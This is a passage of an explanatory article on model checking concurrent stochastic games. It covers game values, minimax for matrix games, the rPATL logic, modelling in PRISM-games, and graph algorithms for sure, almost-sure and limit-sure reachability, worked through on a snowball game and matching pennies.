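# Model checking concurrent stochastic games

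## What is a concurrent stochastic game, and what does it mean to solve one?

Model checking is a technique for verifying hardware, software and other systems. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A program then decides whether the model satisfies the requirement. If it doesn't, the program also produces a counterexample, an execution of the model that shows the source of the problem. The *Turing Lecture* by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis traces the field to papers written in 1981 by Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Sifakis in France.

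Many systems also involve chance, because messages get lost, parts fail or sensors misread. Probabilistic model checking is the formal modelling and analysis of such stochastic systems, and the answer is often a probability (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). A concurrent stochastic game adds agents that have their own aims and act at the same time. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example requirement that a vehicle's control software can always stop it safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do.

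### The model

A concurrent stochastic game has a finite set of players, a finite set of states, and for each player a finite set of actions available in each state. In every round, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. With two players, if the current state is s and the players choose a and b, the transition function δ gives a probability distribution δ(s, a, b) over states, from which the next state is drawn. A play is the infinite sequence of states and actions produced by successive rounds. For model checking, the modeller also labels states with facts that hold there ("crash", "goal") and may attach rewards, which are numbers that accumulate along a play and represent energy, time or money.

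Most of the theory concerns two players, but it also covers what a group of players can guarantee against everyone else. A model checker treats the group as one player, called a coalition, whose actions are the joint actions of its members, and treats the remaining players as a second coalition. If three robots have four moves each, a coalition of two has sixteen joint actions and its opponent has four. Treating a coalition as one player assumes that its members coordinate fully, including in their random choices.

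Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015). In Shapley's version, every round has some chance of ending the game whatever the players do, so play stops after finitely many rounds with probability 1 (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Gillette and Everett extended the theory in 1957 to games that may go on forever, according to *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026). Verification needs that extension because controllers and protocols often have no built-in end.

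Computer scientists have studied two special cases for longer. In a turn-based stochastic game, only one player has a real choice in each state, as in backgammon. A Markov decision process (MDP) has only one decision maker, and chance determines everything else. An MDP with no choices is a Markov chain, a purely random process.

The three models also connect in another way. Suppose player 1 settles on fixed probabilities σ(s)(a) for each action a in each state s, and player 2 knows them. Player 2 then faces an MDP, in which action b leads from s to s′ with probability

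Σₐ σ(s)(a) · δ(s, a, b)(s′).

If player 2 fixes such probabilities as well, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the probability of any event is an ordinary calculation.

Turn-based games are easier, but they let the player who moves second see the first player's choice. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, point to distributed systems in which no component learns the others' moves until their combined effect appears. A turn-based model of such a system gives one side information that it would not have.

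### Strategies, goals and the value

A player's strategy maps every possible history of the game to a probability distribution over the actions available to that player. A strategy is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on one action, and memoryless if the distribution depends only on the current state.

The two basic goals are reachability and safety. A play meets a reachability goal if it visits a set T of target states at least once, and a safety goal if it stays forever inside a given set of states. The two are dual, since a play fails to reach T exactly when it stays forever outside T. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player tries to reach T and the other tries to keep the play outside T forever, so exactly one of them succeeds in any play. Other goals limit the number of rounds or concern rewards, such as the expected energy used before reaching T.

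Once both players have fixed their strategies, σ for the reaching player and τ for the blocking player, the probability P(s, σ, τ) of reaching T from state s is a definite number. The value of s is

val(s) = sup over σ of inf over τ of P(s, σ, τ).

For each σ, the inner part of the formula is the worst result an opponent can force, and the outer part is the best of these worst cases over all σ. The formula uses "sup" and "inf" instead of "max" and "min" because a player can sometimes get arbitrarily close to the value even though no strategy attains it.

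The two operations can be swapped without changing the value, even though the original order seems to put the reaching player at a disadvantage by letting the opponent pick τ knowing σ. If the blocking player commits first instead, the result is inf over τ of sup over σ. This number can never be smaller than the original, and a game in which the two are equal is called determined. Asadi and Chatterjee credit Shapley, Everett, and Mertens and Neyman with proving determinacy for the standard goals, including reachability. If the reaching player can guarantee 0.7, or come arbitrarily close to it, and no more, then the blocking player can guarantee 0.3 in the same sense. The two players' values sum to 1 in every state, so an algorithm that computes one also gives the other.

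Solving a game means finding the value of every state, usually along with strategies that guarantee it or nearly so. Memoryless strategies are enough in reachability games. For any ε > 0, each player has one that comes within ε of the value, and the blocking player has one that attains it. Asadi and Chatterjee separate two computational tasks. The exact task is to decide whether val(s) is at least a given threshold, such as the 0.99 in the vehicle example. The approximate task, which practical tools attempt, is to compute a number within a chosen error ε of val(s).

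A value is a guarantee against the worst opponent, so it can underestimate how well a player does in practice. A controller with value 0.9 may do much better on a real road, because other drivers are seldom trying to cause a crash. When the players' aims differ but are not opposed, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

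### Matrix games and why players randomise

Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, observe that a concurrent stochastic game can be viewed as a finite set of matrix games, in which the players' choices in the current game determine which one comes next. In a matrix game, which lasts a single round, one player picks a row of a table and the other simultaneously picks a column. The column player then pays the row player the amount in the entry where the row and column meet.

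Matching pennies is the standard small example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **tails** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player is certain to show a particular side, the column player can win by showing the other, so a deterministic choice guarantees the row player only −1. Tossing the coin to decide which side to show gives the row player an expected payoff of 0 whatever the column player does. The column player can also hold the row player to 0 by tossing a coin, so the value of the game is 0.

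The effect can be larger when the game has states. De Alfaro and colleagues describe a game in which one player throws a snowball at the left or right window in each round, while the other stands behind one of them. A miss leads to another round. If the thrower's strategy is deterministic, some sequence of positions dodges every throw. A guarantee has to hold against all opponents, so the thrower can guarantee a hit only with probability 0. A thrower who tosses a fair coin each time hits with probability 1/2 per round. The chance of still missing after n rounds is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the thrower eventually hits with probability 1. Randomising makes no such difference in turn-based reachability games with finitely many states. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) recall in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* that the reaching player in these games always has an optimal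 strategy that is both memoryless and deterministic.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every one-round game with a finite payoff table has a value, v*. The row player has a randomised choice that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v*, whatever the column player does, and the column player has one that keeps the expected payoff to at most v*, whatever the row player does.

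A linear program, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the number. Write zᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, and xᵢ for the probability of playing row i. Then maximise v subject to

- x₁z₁ⱼ + … + xₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j,
- x₁ + … + xₗ = 1, with no xᵢ negative.

Each constraint of the first kind requires the row player's mixture to earn at least v against one column. Mixtures of columns need no constraints of their own, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against single columns. The column player solves the mirror-image program, minimising v so that no row earns more than v against the column mixture. The two programs are duals, so by duality theory their optimal values are equal. Brown University's lecture notes on two-person games prove the minimax theorem this way, and present this proof as preferable to von Neumann's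 fixed-point argument because it shows how to construct the optimal strategies.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues solve the program for rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the column constraints are x₂ − x₃ ≥ v, x₃ − x₁ ≥ v and x₁ − x₂ ≥ v. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 3v, so v cannot exceed 0, and playing each action with probability 1/3 achieves 0. If draws are replayed and the row player's goal is to be the first to win a round, the same mixture guarantees success with probability 1/2.

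For tables with two rows and two columns no solver is necessary. Call the entries a and b in the first row, c and d in the second. First look for a saddle point, an entry that is smallest in its row and largest in its column. If there is one, it is the value, and neither player needs to randomise. If there is none, the row player should choose the probability p of the first row so that both columns give the same payoff:

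pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, hence p = (d − c)/(a + d − b − c).

Putting this p back into either side gives

value = (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

The column player's probability for the first column is (d − b)/(a + d − b − c), by the same reasoning.

LibreTexts' *Non Strictly Determined Games* includes a version of matching pennies in which each player shows a dime or a quarter. The row player takes both coins if they match, and the column player takes both if they differ. The row player's payoffs in cents are (10, −10) for the dime and (−25, 25) for the quarter. There is no saddle point, and the formula gives a value of (250 − 250)/70 = 0, so the game is fair. To guarantee breaking even on average, the row player must show the dime with probability 50/70 = 5/7.

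Skipping the check for a saddle point leads to wrong answers. In the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), the entry 2 is a saddle point, so the value is 2. The formula would give 2.5, using p = 3/2, which is not a valid probability.

### The snowball game

The running example is a small game that Kiefer and colleagues call the snowball game. De Alfaro and colleagues, who adapted it from a 1981 paper, call it hide-or-run. The reaching player is hiding and wants to get home dry. The blocking player has one snowball. In each round, the reaching player hides or runs and, at the same time, the blocking player throws or waits.

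| | throw | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **run** | hit: the reaching player loses | home: the reaching player wins |
| **hide** | the ball is spent: the reaching player wins | the same state again |

These rules are deterministic, so any randomness in a play comes from the players' strategies. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) adds slippery ground to the game. If the player runs while the opponent waits, the player wins, stays in the hiding place, or falls and loses, each with probability 1/3. The other three pairs of moves have the same outcomes as before.

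Neither action is enough on its own, because a player who always runs loses if the opponent throws in the first round, and one who always hides never gets home if the opponent always waits. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) presents the game from the thrower's side, as a safety game in which an endless stand-off counts as success for the thrower.

We turn the hiding state into a matrix game by replacing each outcome with the value of the state it leads to, averaging where chance is involved. Home is worth 1, a hit is worth 0, and the hiding state is worth an unknown v. Without slipping, the rows are (0, 1) for run and (1, v) for hide. With slipping, they are (0, (1 + v)/3) and (1, v). The matrix contains v because one outcome is to play the same round again, and v must equal the value of the matrix game.

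Without slipping, this is enough to find v. For any v below 1, the table has no saddle point and the formula gives 1/(2 − v), which is larger than v, so v must be 1. The reaching player can therefore get home with probability as close to 1 as desired by running only rarely.

With slipping, the equation has many solutions. For v below 1/2, the formula gives (1 + v)/(4 − 2v), which is again larger than v, so no solution lies there. For v from 1/2 to 1, hide against wait is a saddle point and the table's value is v itself, so every number in that range satisfies the equation. The true value is the smallest solution, 1/2, which is also the figure Grobelna and colleagues give. A larger value would depend on the option of staying in the hiding place, but a player who stays there forever never gets home.

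## How is a strategic property written down and put to a model checker?

One English sentence was enough to state the problem for the snowball game, but English is riskier with larger models. "The robot reaches its goal within ten steps" doesn't specify who is trying to achieve this, who may interfere, or whether a crash on the way matters. Model checkers for stochastic games therefore take requirements in rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. The first version of the logic covered only turn-based games, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues adapted it to concurrent games in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*.

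### The parts of a formula

rPATL combines three older pieces of notation. The coalition operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ comes from ATL, a logic for games, and means that the players in C have a strategy that works whatever everyone else does. The probability operator P comes from PCTL, a logic for systems with chance, where P≥0.9 [ψ] means that ψ happens with probability at least 0.9. The operator R comes from the property language of the model checker PRISM and does the same job for expected rewards. Put together,

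⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ]

is true in a state s if the coalition C has a strategy that, starting from s, makes ψ happen with probability at least q against every strategy of the other players. The bound can also be >, ≤ or <. The reward version is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{r}≤x [ρ], where r names the rewards to count.

Here ψ is a path formula, a statement about a whole play. It takes one of these forms:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds after one round.
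- φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("bounded until"): φ₂ holds at some point within k rounds, and φ₁ holds in every state before that point.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): the same with no limit on the number of rounds.

Each φ is a state formula, which is true or false in a single state. A state formula can be a label such as "crash", a formula built from other state formulas with "not" (¬) and "and", or another coalition formula.

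In the snowball game without slipping, the highest probability of X home that the hiding player can guarantee is 1/2, the value of the matrix with rows (0, 1) for run and (1, 0) for hide. The reachability goal F home ("eventually home") abbreviates true U home. The grammar has no "always", so to require that the play stay in safe states forever with probability at least 0.99, the modeller writes the equivalent condition that F ¬safe has probability at most 0.01.

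"Until" is easy to misread because the left-hand condition has to hold only before the right-hand one becomes true. A robot that crashes in the same state where it reaches its goal still satisfies ¬crash U goal. To rule that out, the modeller has to write ¬crash U (goal ∧ ¬crash).

A reward structure attaches numbers to states, to joint actions, or to both. rPATL has these ways of turning the numbers into a quantity for a play:

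- I=k ("instantaneous reward"): the reward of the state reached after k rounds, such as the length of a queue at that moment.
- C≤k ("cumulative reward"): the total over the first k rounds.
- F φ (reward until a target is reached): the total collected before the first state in which φ holds.

A play that never reaches the target is usually given infinite reward. The PRISM FAQ justifies this with the example of time, which keeps adding up if the target is never reached. In the snowball game without slipping, suppose each round adds 1 to the reward and the hiding player wants to minimise the expected total before getting home. This player can get home with probability 0.99, but the expected total is still infinite, because the thrower can answer any strategy with one that leaves some chance that the hider never gets home. Earlier versions of rPATL also allowed plays that never reach the target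 to count as 0 or as whatever they had accumulated. Kwiatkowska and colleagues kept only the infinite version when they extended the logic in 2020.

### Three formulas read aloud

Their example has two robots moving at the same time over a grid of cells, each trying to reach its own goal. Moves may fail at random. The first formula is

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤10 goal₁].

This query is for the maximum probability with which robot 1 can guarantee reaching its goal within ten steps, without crashing first, however robot 2 moves. The "=?" makes it a numerical query, which has no threshold and returns the coalition's value. Numerical queries help when an engineer has no threshold in mind and wants to know what is achievable. A coalition that wants the event to be unlikely uses Pmin=?. Because the games are determined, ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩ Pmax=? and ⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩ Pmin=? give the same number for the same event.

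The second formula uses a reward structure that puts 1 on every state labelled "crash" and 0 on the rest:

⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩ R{crashes}≤1.5 [F goal₂].

The formula means that robot 2 can ensure that it crashes at most 1.5 times on average before reaching its goal, whatever robot 1 does. It is true or false in each state. It can hold only if robot 2's strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, because a play that never reaches the goal has infinite reward.

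The third formula has one coalition formula inside another:

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F ⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩ R{steps}≥10 [F goal₂]].

Kwiatkowska and colleagues read the formula as the maximum probability with which robot 1 can get to a state where robot 2's expected time to its goal is at least 10 steps. Under the semantics, however, the inner formula only requires that robot 2 can make its own journey last ten steps, which it can usually do by wandering about. The inner coalition should be rbt₁ if the formula is meant to express that robot 1 can keep robot 2 from its goal for ten steps. Such mistakes are easy to make in rPATL because the double brackets name the player who wants the bound to hold, who need not be the player the reward is about.

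Only the outermost operator can be a numerical query, because the operators inside it must determine whether each state is a target. The 2020 version of the logic can also express equilibria between players whose goals are not opposed, using formulas with a colon between two coalitions, as in ⟨⟨rbt₁:rbt₂⟩⟩.

### From many players to two

To check a formula with a single coalition C, the model checker builds a two-player game between C and all the other players. This coalition game keeps the states, labels and rewards of the original. Each side's action set is the product of its members' action sets, so a side of three members with four actions each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint actions. A member with nothing to choose in some state gets a single idle action there, which does not change the number of joint actions.

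If six robots with four moves each split three against three, the matrix game at a state has 64 rows and 64 columns, or 4,096 entries. Splitting them one against five gives 4 rows and 1,024 columns, which is again 4,096 entries. The choice of coalition changes the shape of the matrix but not the number of entries, and each extra robot multiplies that number by four. If C contains all the players, it has no opponents and the coalition game is an MDP.

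The reduction assumes that the members of C can randomise together, which real teams may be unable to do. Suppose two teammates and an opponent simultaneously choose left or right, and the team wins if the teammates choose the same side and the opponent chooses the other. With a shared coin that the opponent can't see, the teammates always agree and win with probability 1/2. If they randomise independently, the most they can guarantee is 1/4. The coalition game has value 1/2, which is too optimistic for robots that have no shared source of randomness hidden from the opponent.

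*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies the version with private coins and introduces a logic for it, Individually Randomised Alternating-time Temporal Logic. The paper proves that memoryless strategies are still enough for deciding whether a team can reach its target with probability above a threshold, and that this problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

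### Checking from the inside out

For each state formula φ, the model checker computes Sat(φ), the set of states where φ is true. It starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards. For a label, it reads the set off the model. For "not" it takes the complement of a set, and for "and" the intersection of two. For a coalition formula, it has to solve a game. If the bound is ≥ q, it computes the value of every state and keeps those with value at least q. If the bound is an upper one such as ≤ q, it solves the game with the opponents maximising and keeps the states with value at most q. Comparing values with thresholds can disagree with the definition when a value equals the threshold and no strategy attains it, as in the snowball game without slipping.

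To check the nested robot formula with rbt₁ as the inner coalition, the model checker first collects the states labelled goal₂. It then solves a game in which robot 1 tries to lengthen robot 2's journey and robot 2 tries to shorten it, and marks every state where the expected number of steps is at least 10. It treats these marks as an ordinary label in a second game, where robot 1 tries to reach a marked state and robot 2 tries to avoid all marked states. The values of this second game are the answer to the query.

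The two games have separate strategies. In the second, robot 2 ignores its own goal and acts only as a blocker, even where this would be strange behaviour for a real robot. Nesting also makes numerical accuracy more important. For formulas without a round limit, the model checker only approximates the values, so a state whose true value is very close to 10 can end up on the wrong side of the bound, which gives the second game the wrong target set.

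The model checker handles each operator once, so the work grows linearly with the length of the formula. Solving the games takes most of the time.

### PRISM-games and its modelling language

PRISM-games is a free, open-source extension of PRISM. According to PRISM's website, it handles turn-based games, concurrent games and turn-based games with real-time clocks. Version 3.0, released in May 2020, added support for concurrent games and equilibria. The newest release listed on PRISM's news page is 3.2.2, from January 2026, which added support for a shared binary file format for models. PRISM has separate version numbers and reached 4.11 in October 2026.

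A model consists of modules. Each module has variables with finite ranges, and the values of all the variables together make up the state. Commands describe how the variables change:

```
[action] guard -> p1 : update1 + ... + pn : updaten;
```

The guard is a condition on the variables. When it holds, the command is available, and executing it applies one of the updates, chosen with the given probabilities. A prime marks a variable's new value, so s'=1 sets s to 1.

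In ordinary PRISM models, modules move together when their commands share an action label. That doesn't suit simultaneous choice, where players pick different actions and the outcome depends on the combination. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues describe in *PRISM-games 3.0* how the modeller of a concurrent game assigns modules to players. In each round, every player chooses one available command from its own modules, or idles if none is available, and all the chosen commands execute at once. Other commands can be labelled with a list of actions, and they apply when the players choose that combination.

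The snowball game with slipping can be written like this:

```
csg

player hider m1 endplayer
player thrower m2 endplayer

module m1
  [run]  true -> true;
  [hide] true -> true;
endmodule

module m2
  [throw] true -> true;
  [wait]  true -> true;
endmodule

module outcome   // 0 = hiding place, 1 = home, 2 = wet
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [run,throw]  s=0 -> (s'=2);
  [run,wait]   s=0 -> 1/3:(s'=1) + 1/3:(s'=0) + 1/3:(s'=2);
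  [hide,throw] s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [hide,wait]  s=0 -> (s'=0);
endmodule

label "home" = s=1;
```

The first line declares a concurrent stochastic game. Modules m1 and m2 only offer choices; their commands change nothing. The module "outcome" belongs to no player, so it must leave nothing to choose, and it has exactly one command for each pair of actions. Once s is 1 or 2, none of its commands applies and s stays as it is. The query is

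```
<<hider>> Pmax=? [ F "home" ]
```

and its exact answer is the 1/2 found by hand earlier. Changing the [run,wait] line to set s to 1 with certainty gives the game without slipping.

In some models, the players' own variables must change together. In the tool paper's main example, two users share a radio channel, and when both transmit, both messages get through with probability q₂. If each user's module drew its own random result, one message could succeed while the other failed. So a separate module for the channel makes a single draw and records in a variable c whether the messages collided. Each user's "transmit" command then sets that user's "sent" variable according to c', the new value of c. The language allows such references to new values as long as they aren't circular. The earlier version of the language, from the paper that brought rPATL to concurrent games, could not express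 this because it required each player's updates to be independent of the other players' choices. Reward structures can also use action lists. For example, a reward of 1 on the pair of "transmit" actions counts the rounds in which both users transmit.

PRISM-games builds the game explicitly from the model text, storing individual states and their transitions in a sparse matrix. It uses LPsolve, a linear programming library, to solve the matrix game at each state. Symbolic model checking instead represents sets of states by compact diagrams. Version 3.2 added this for turn-based games in 2023.

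The user can ask for a strategy that achieves the number or truth value, as well as for the result itself. PRISM's worked example of repeated rock-paper-scissors displays the synthesised strategy as a graph, and it is the same equal mixture as before. According to PRISM's *Instructions*, the tool can also build a new game in which one player follows the synthesised strategy, and check other formulas on that game. For example, an engineer could synthesise a controller that avoids crashes, keep its strategy fixed, and then compute the most energy that the other players can make it use.

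## Which states can be settled without computing probabilities?

In many games, some states have a value of exactly 0 or 1 regardless of the sizes of the probabilities. In the snowball game, for example, a player who is already wet will never get home. Model checkers look for such states before they do any numerical work, by analysing the game as a graph. This step, called qualitative precomputation, also finds much less obvious cases.

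For each state and each pair of actions, the analysis needs to know only which states can come next. A successor with probability 0.9 counts the same as one with probability 0.0001. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014), in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, point out that the results therefore still hold when the modeller's probabilities are slightly wrong. They also mention that an engineer wants the qualitative answer for a randomised scheduler that should let every thread of a program make progress with probability 1. They add that even when a lower probability would be enough, choosing the threshold is hard because every model simplifies the real system.

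The examples below are the snowball game without slipping and a version of matching pennies that continues until the coins match, at which point the reaching player wins. The running times come from de Alfaro and colleagues, who measure a game's size by counting the possible successors over all states and pairs of actions.

### States with value 0

A state has value 0 if the blocking player can keep the play away from the target forever without taking any risk. The algorithm for finding these states is short:

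1. Start with the set V of all states outside the target.
2. Remove from V every state in which the blocking player has no single action that keeps all possible successors in V, whatever the reaching player does.
3. Repeat step 2 until V stops changing.

The result is the largest set outside the target in which the blocking player always has a safe action. Randomising doesn't help the blocking player here, because a mixture of actions is safe only if every action in it is safe.

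Every state that the algorithm removes has a value above 0. If the reaching player picks uniformly at random among all available actions, each removed state has some chance of leading directly to the target or to a state removed earlier, whatever the blocking player does. So there is some chance of reaching the target within as many rounds as there are states.

In the snowball game, V starts with the hiding place and the wet state. The hiding place is removed at once because throwing fails to keep the play in V if the other player hides, and waiting fails if the other player runs. The wet state remains and has value 0. In matching pennies, V starts with the only state where play continues. Either side of the coin might produce a match, so this state is removed too and no state has value 0.

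If the program rechecks all states after each removal, its running time is quadratic in the size of the game. The running time becomes linear if the program instead works backwards from each removed state to the states that could lead there.

### Three degrees of certainty

At the other end of the scale, de Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three kinds of winning state:

- Sure: the reaching player has a strategy with which every possible play reaches the target.
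- Almost-sure: the reaching player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 against every opponent.
- Limit-sure: for every ε > 0, the reaching player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent. This is the same as having value 1.

Every sure state is almost-sure, and every almost-sure state is limit-sure.

The sure states are the easiest to find. The algorithm starts with the target and keeps adding states in which the reaching player has an action that leads only to states already in the set, whatever the opponent does. This takes linear time. From a sure state, the reaching player needs at most as many rounds to reach the target as there are states.

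In both example games, the only sure state is the target. In matching pennies, the coins could differ in every round forever. That play has probability 0, but it is possible, so the state is not sure.

### Finding the almost-sure states

To win with probability 1, the reaching player must never risk entering a state from which winning with probability 1 is impossible, and must always keep some chance of progress. Giving up risky actions makes it easier for the blocking player to prevent progress, which may rule out more states and so make more actions risky. The algorithm therefore uses nested loops. It keeps a candidate set U, initially all states, and a list of the reaching player's allowed actions, initially all actions.

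1. Find the largest set C of non-target states in U where the blocking player can hold the play forever, given that the reaching player uses only allowed actions. This is the value-0 algorithm applied to a restricted game.
2. Remove C from U. Then keep removing states in which every allowed action of the reaching player might lead out of what is left.
3. Strike out every action of the reaching player that might lead out of the new U.
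4. Return to step 1 until U stops changing.

In the final set U, the reaching player wins by choosing uniformly at random among the allowed actions. The play then never leaves U. If U has N states, the player reaches the target within any N rounds with at least some fixed probability q > 0, whatever the blocking player does. The chance of still missing it after nN rounds is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to 0, and the expected number of rounds is finite. The strategy is also easy to carry out because, as Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen note, with m actions it never uses a positive probability smaller than 1/m.

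Each pass through the loop takes linear time, and every pass except the last removes at least one state, so the whole algorithm takes at most quadratic time.

One pass is enough for matching pennies. The blocking player cannot keep the play in any state, so C is empty and U still contains both states. The winning strategy is to toss the coin.

In the snowball game, the first pass puts the wet state in C. The hiding place and home remain in U, and the algorithm removes running because it might end with a hit. In the second pass, the only action left in the hiding place is to hide, so the thrower can keep the play there by always waiting. The hiding place therefore goes into C, and the final set contains only home.

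The thrower can therefore keep the hider's chance of getting home below 1, but only with unlimited memory. If the thrower's strategy has finite memory, the hider can hide in every round where a throw is possible and run in any round where it is not. If a round comes with no chance of a throw, the hider gets home in that round. If every round has some chance of a throw, finite memory keeps these chances above some fixed positive number, so the thrower eventually throws while the hider is hiding. In both cases the hider gets home with probability 1.

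A strategy that counts the rounds avoids this. In a simplified form of the construction by de Alfaro and colleagues, the thrower waits in round j, counting from 0, with probability 2 to the power −1/2^(j+1), and otherwise throws. The chance of a throw is about 0.29 in the first round, 0.16 in the second and 0.08 in the third. It is never 0, so a hider who runs with positive probability in any round risks a hit. But it shrinks so fast that the thrower waits forever with probability 1/2, which leaves a hider who never runs stuck.

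### Finding the limit-sure states

The hiding place is not almost-sure, yet its value is 1. Suppose the hider runs with a small probability ε in each round, and the thrower throws with probability q. In that round, the hider gets home with probability ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q and takes a hit with probability εq. The first number divided by the second is

1/q + 1/ε − 2,

which is smallest at q = 1, where it equals (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.01, the chance of getting home is always at least 99 times the chance of a hit, so the hider gets home with probability at least 0.99. In general the strategy guarantees 1 − ε.

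De Alfaro and colleagues turn this into a general test, which they call limit escape. Take a candidate set U and a set C of non-target states inside it. Leaving C is progress unless the play also leaves U, which is a loss. A state in C passes the test if, for any ratio, however large, the reaching player can make leaving C in one round at least that many times as likely as leaving U, whatever the opponent does.

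The test needs no arithmetic. It builds a set A of the reaching player's actions and a set B of the blocking player's actions, both empty at first.

1. Add to A every action of the reaching player that can lead out of U only against blocking actions already in B. In the first round B is empty, so only actions with no risk qualify.
2. Add to B every action of the blocking player against which some action in A might lead out of C.
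3. Repeat both steps until neither set grows. The state passes if B now contains all the blocking player's actions.

In the snowball game, with C containing only the hiding place and U containing the hiding place and home, the test goes as follows.

| Round | Added to A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | hide, which carries no risk | throw, because hiding from a throw leads home |
| 1 | run, whose only risk is a throw | wait, because running while the thrower waits leads home |

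B now contains both of the thrower's actions, so the hiding place passes.

The round numbers also give the strategy. Each action that entered A in round i ≥ 1 gets probability εⁱ, and the actions from round 0 share the remaining probability equally. Against a blocking action that entered B in round i, some action with probability of about εⁱ might lead out of C. Any action that risks leaving U against that blocking action entered A in a later round, so its probability is at most εⁱ⁺¹. Progress is therefore more likely than loss by a factor of order 1/ε.

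A game with three actions on each side needs a second power of ε:

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | win | play again | play again |
| **a₁** | lose | win | play again |
| **a₂** | lose | lose | win |

The test adds a₀ and b₀ in round 0, a₁ and b₁ in round 1, and a₂ and b₂ in round 2. The reaching player plays a₁ with probability ε and a₂ with probability ε². With ε = 0.01, the reaching player wins with probability 0.9899 against the blocking player's best reply, b₀.

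If B stops growing before it contains all the blocking player's actions, that player can choose uniformly at random among the missing ones. The actions in A then never lead out of C. For each of the reaching player's other actions, the chance of leaving U is at least a fixed fraction of the chance of leaving C, so the ratio stays bounded.

This happens when the ground is slippery. Hiding enters A and throwing enters B as before, but running now risks a fall even when the thrower waits, and waiting is not in B. The hiding place fails the test, so its value is below 1. The value-0 algorithm still removes it, so its value is also above 0. The numerical phase has to compute the value, which is 1/2.

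The probability of a fall doesn't affect the test, as long as it is above zero. If running while the thrower waited led home except for a one-in-a-million fall, the value would be 0.999999 and the state would still fail. If a modeller left out the fall altogether, the value would be 1. Errors in the nonzero probabilities therefore don't change the result of the graph analysis, but a missing transition can.

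The full limit-sure algorithm uses the almost-sure algorithm's outer loop with two changes. It computes C by starting with all non-target states in U and repeatedly removing those that pass the limit-escape test. It also lets the reaching player keep all actions, since a small risk is now acceptable. In the snowball game, the first pass again puts only the wet state in C. In the second pass, the hiding place passes the test, so C is empty and the hiding place stays in U. In matching pennies, B is complete after round 0 of the test, and the loop ends after one pass.

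Stopping the test after round 0 gives exactly the condition for almost-sure winning, which is progress with no risk. In turn-based games, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide because later rounds add nothing to the test. If the blocking player has only one action in a state, B is either complete after round 0 or stays empty. If the reaching player has only one action, that action enters A in round 0 or never. Etessami, Martinov and colleagues (2018) also identify simultaneous moves as the reason why value 1 splits into two cases in *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games*.

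As C shrinks, more pairs of actions lead out of it, so the sets A and B at the remaining states can only grow. The program can therefore keep these sets after each removal and extend them as needed. One pass then takes linear time, and the whole algorithm takes quadratic time. Running the test from scratch after every removal would take more than quadratic time.

| | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
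|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | linear | quadratic | quadratic |
| Reaching player's strategy | deterministic, memoryless | randomised, memoryless | randomised, memoryless, a different one for each ε |
| Rounds to the target | at most the number of states | finite on average | no finite average in general |
| Matching pennies, before a match | no | yes | yes |
| Snowball game, hiding place | no | no | yes |

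Limit-sure strategies can be impractical even though the algorithm finds them quickly. When several states pass the test one after another, a risk in one state must be small compared with the progress in others. De Alfaro and colleagues number the states from 0 in the order they are removed, and replace ε in state i by ε to the power (M + 2)ⁱ, where M is the largest number of actions in any state. With two actions per state, the exponent for the tenth state is 4⁹ = 262,144. According to Etessami and colleagues, some games need probabilities that shrink this fast, so a program must store them compactly.

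Both algorithms have extensions to games with infinitely many states. Etessami and colleagues study populations, for example of cells, in which two players' simultaneous choices affect each individual's offspring and the goal is for an individual of a certain type to appear. They decide in polynomial time whether the value is 0, whether the goal is almost-sure, and whether it is limit-sure. An almost-sure strategy in these games may need to depend on the history, unlike in finite games. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023) applies the almost-sure algorithm to systems that communicate over unreliable channels. The sets of states are infinite but have finite descriptions, and the loop still ends after finitely many passes.

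### When the value and the definition disagree

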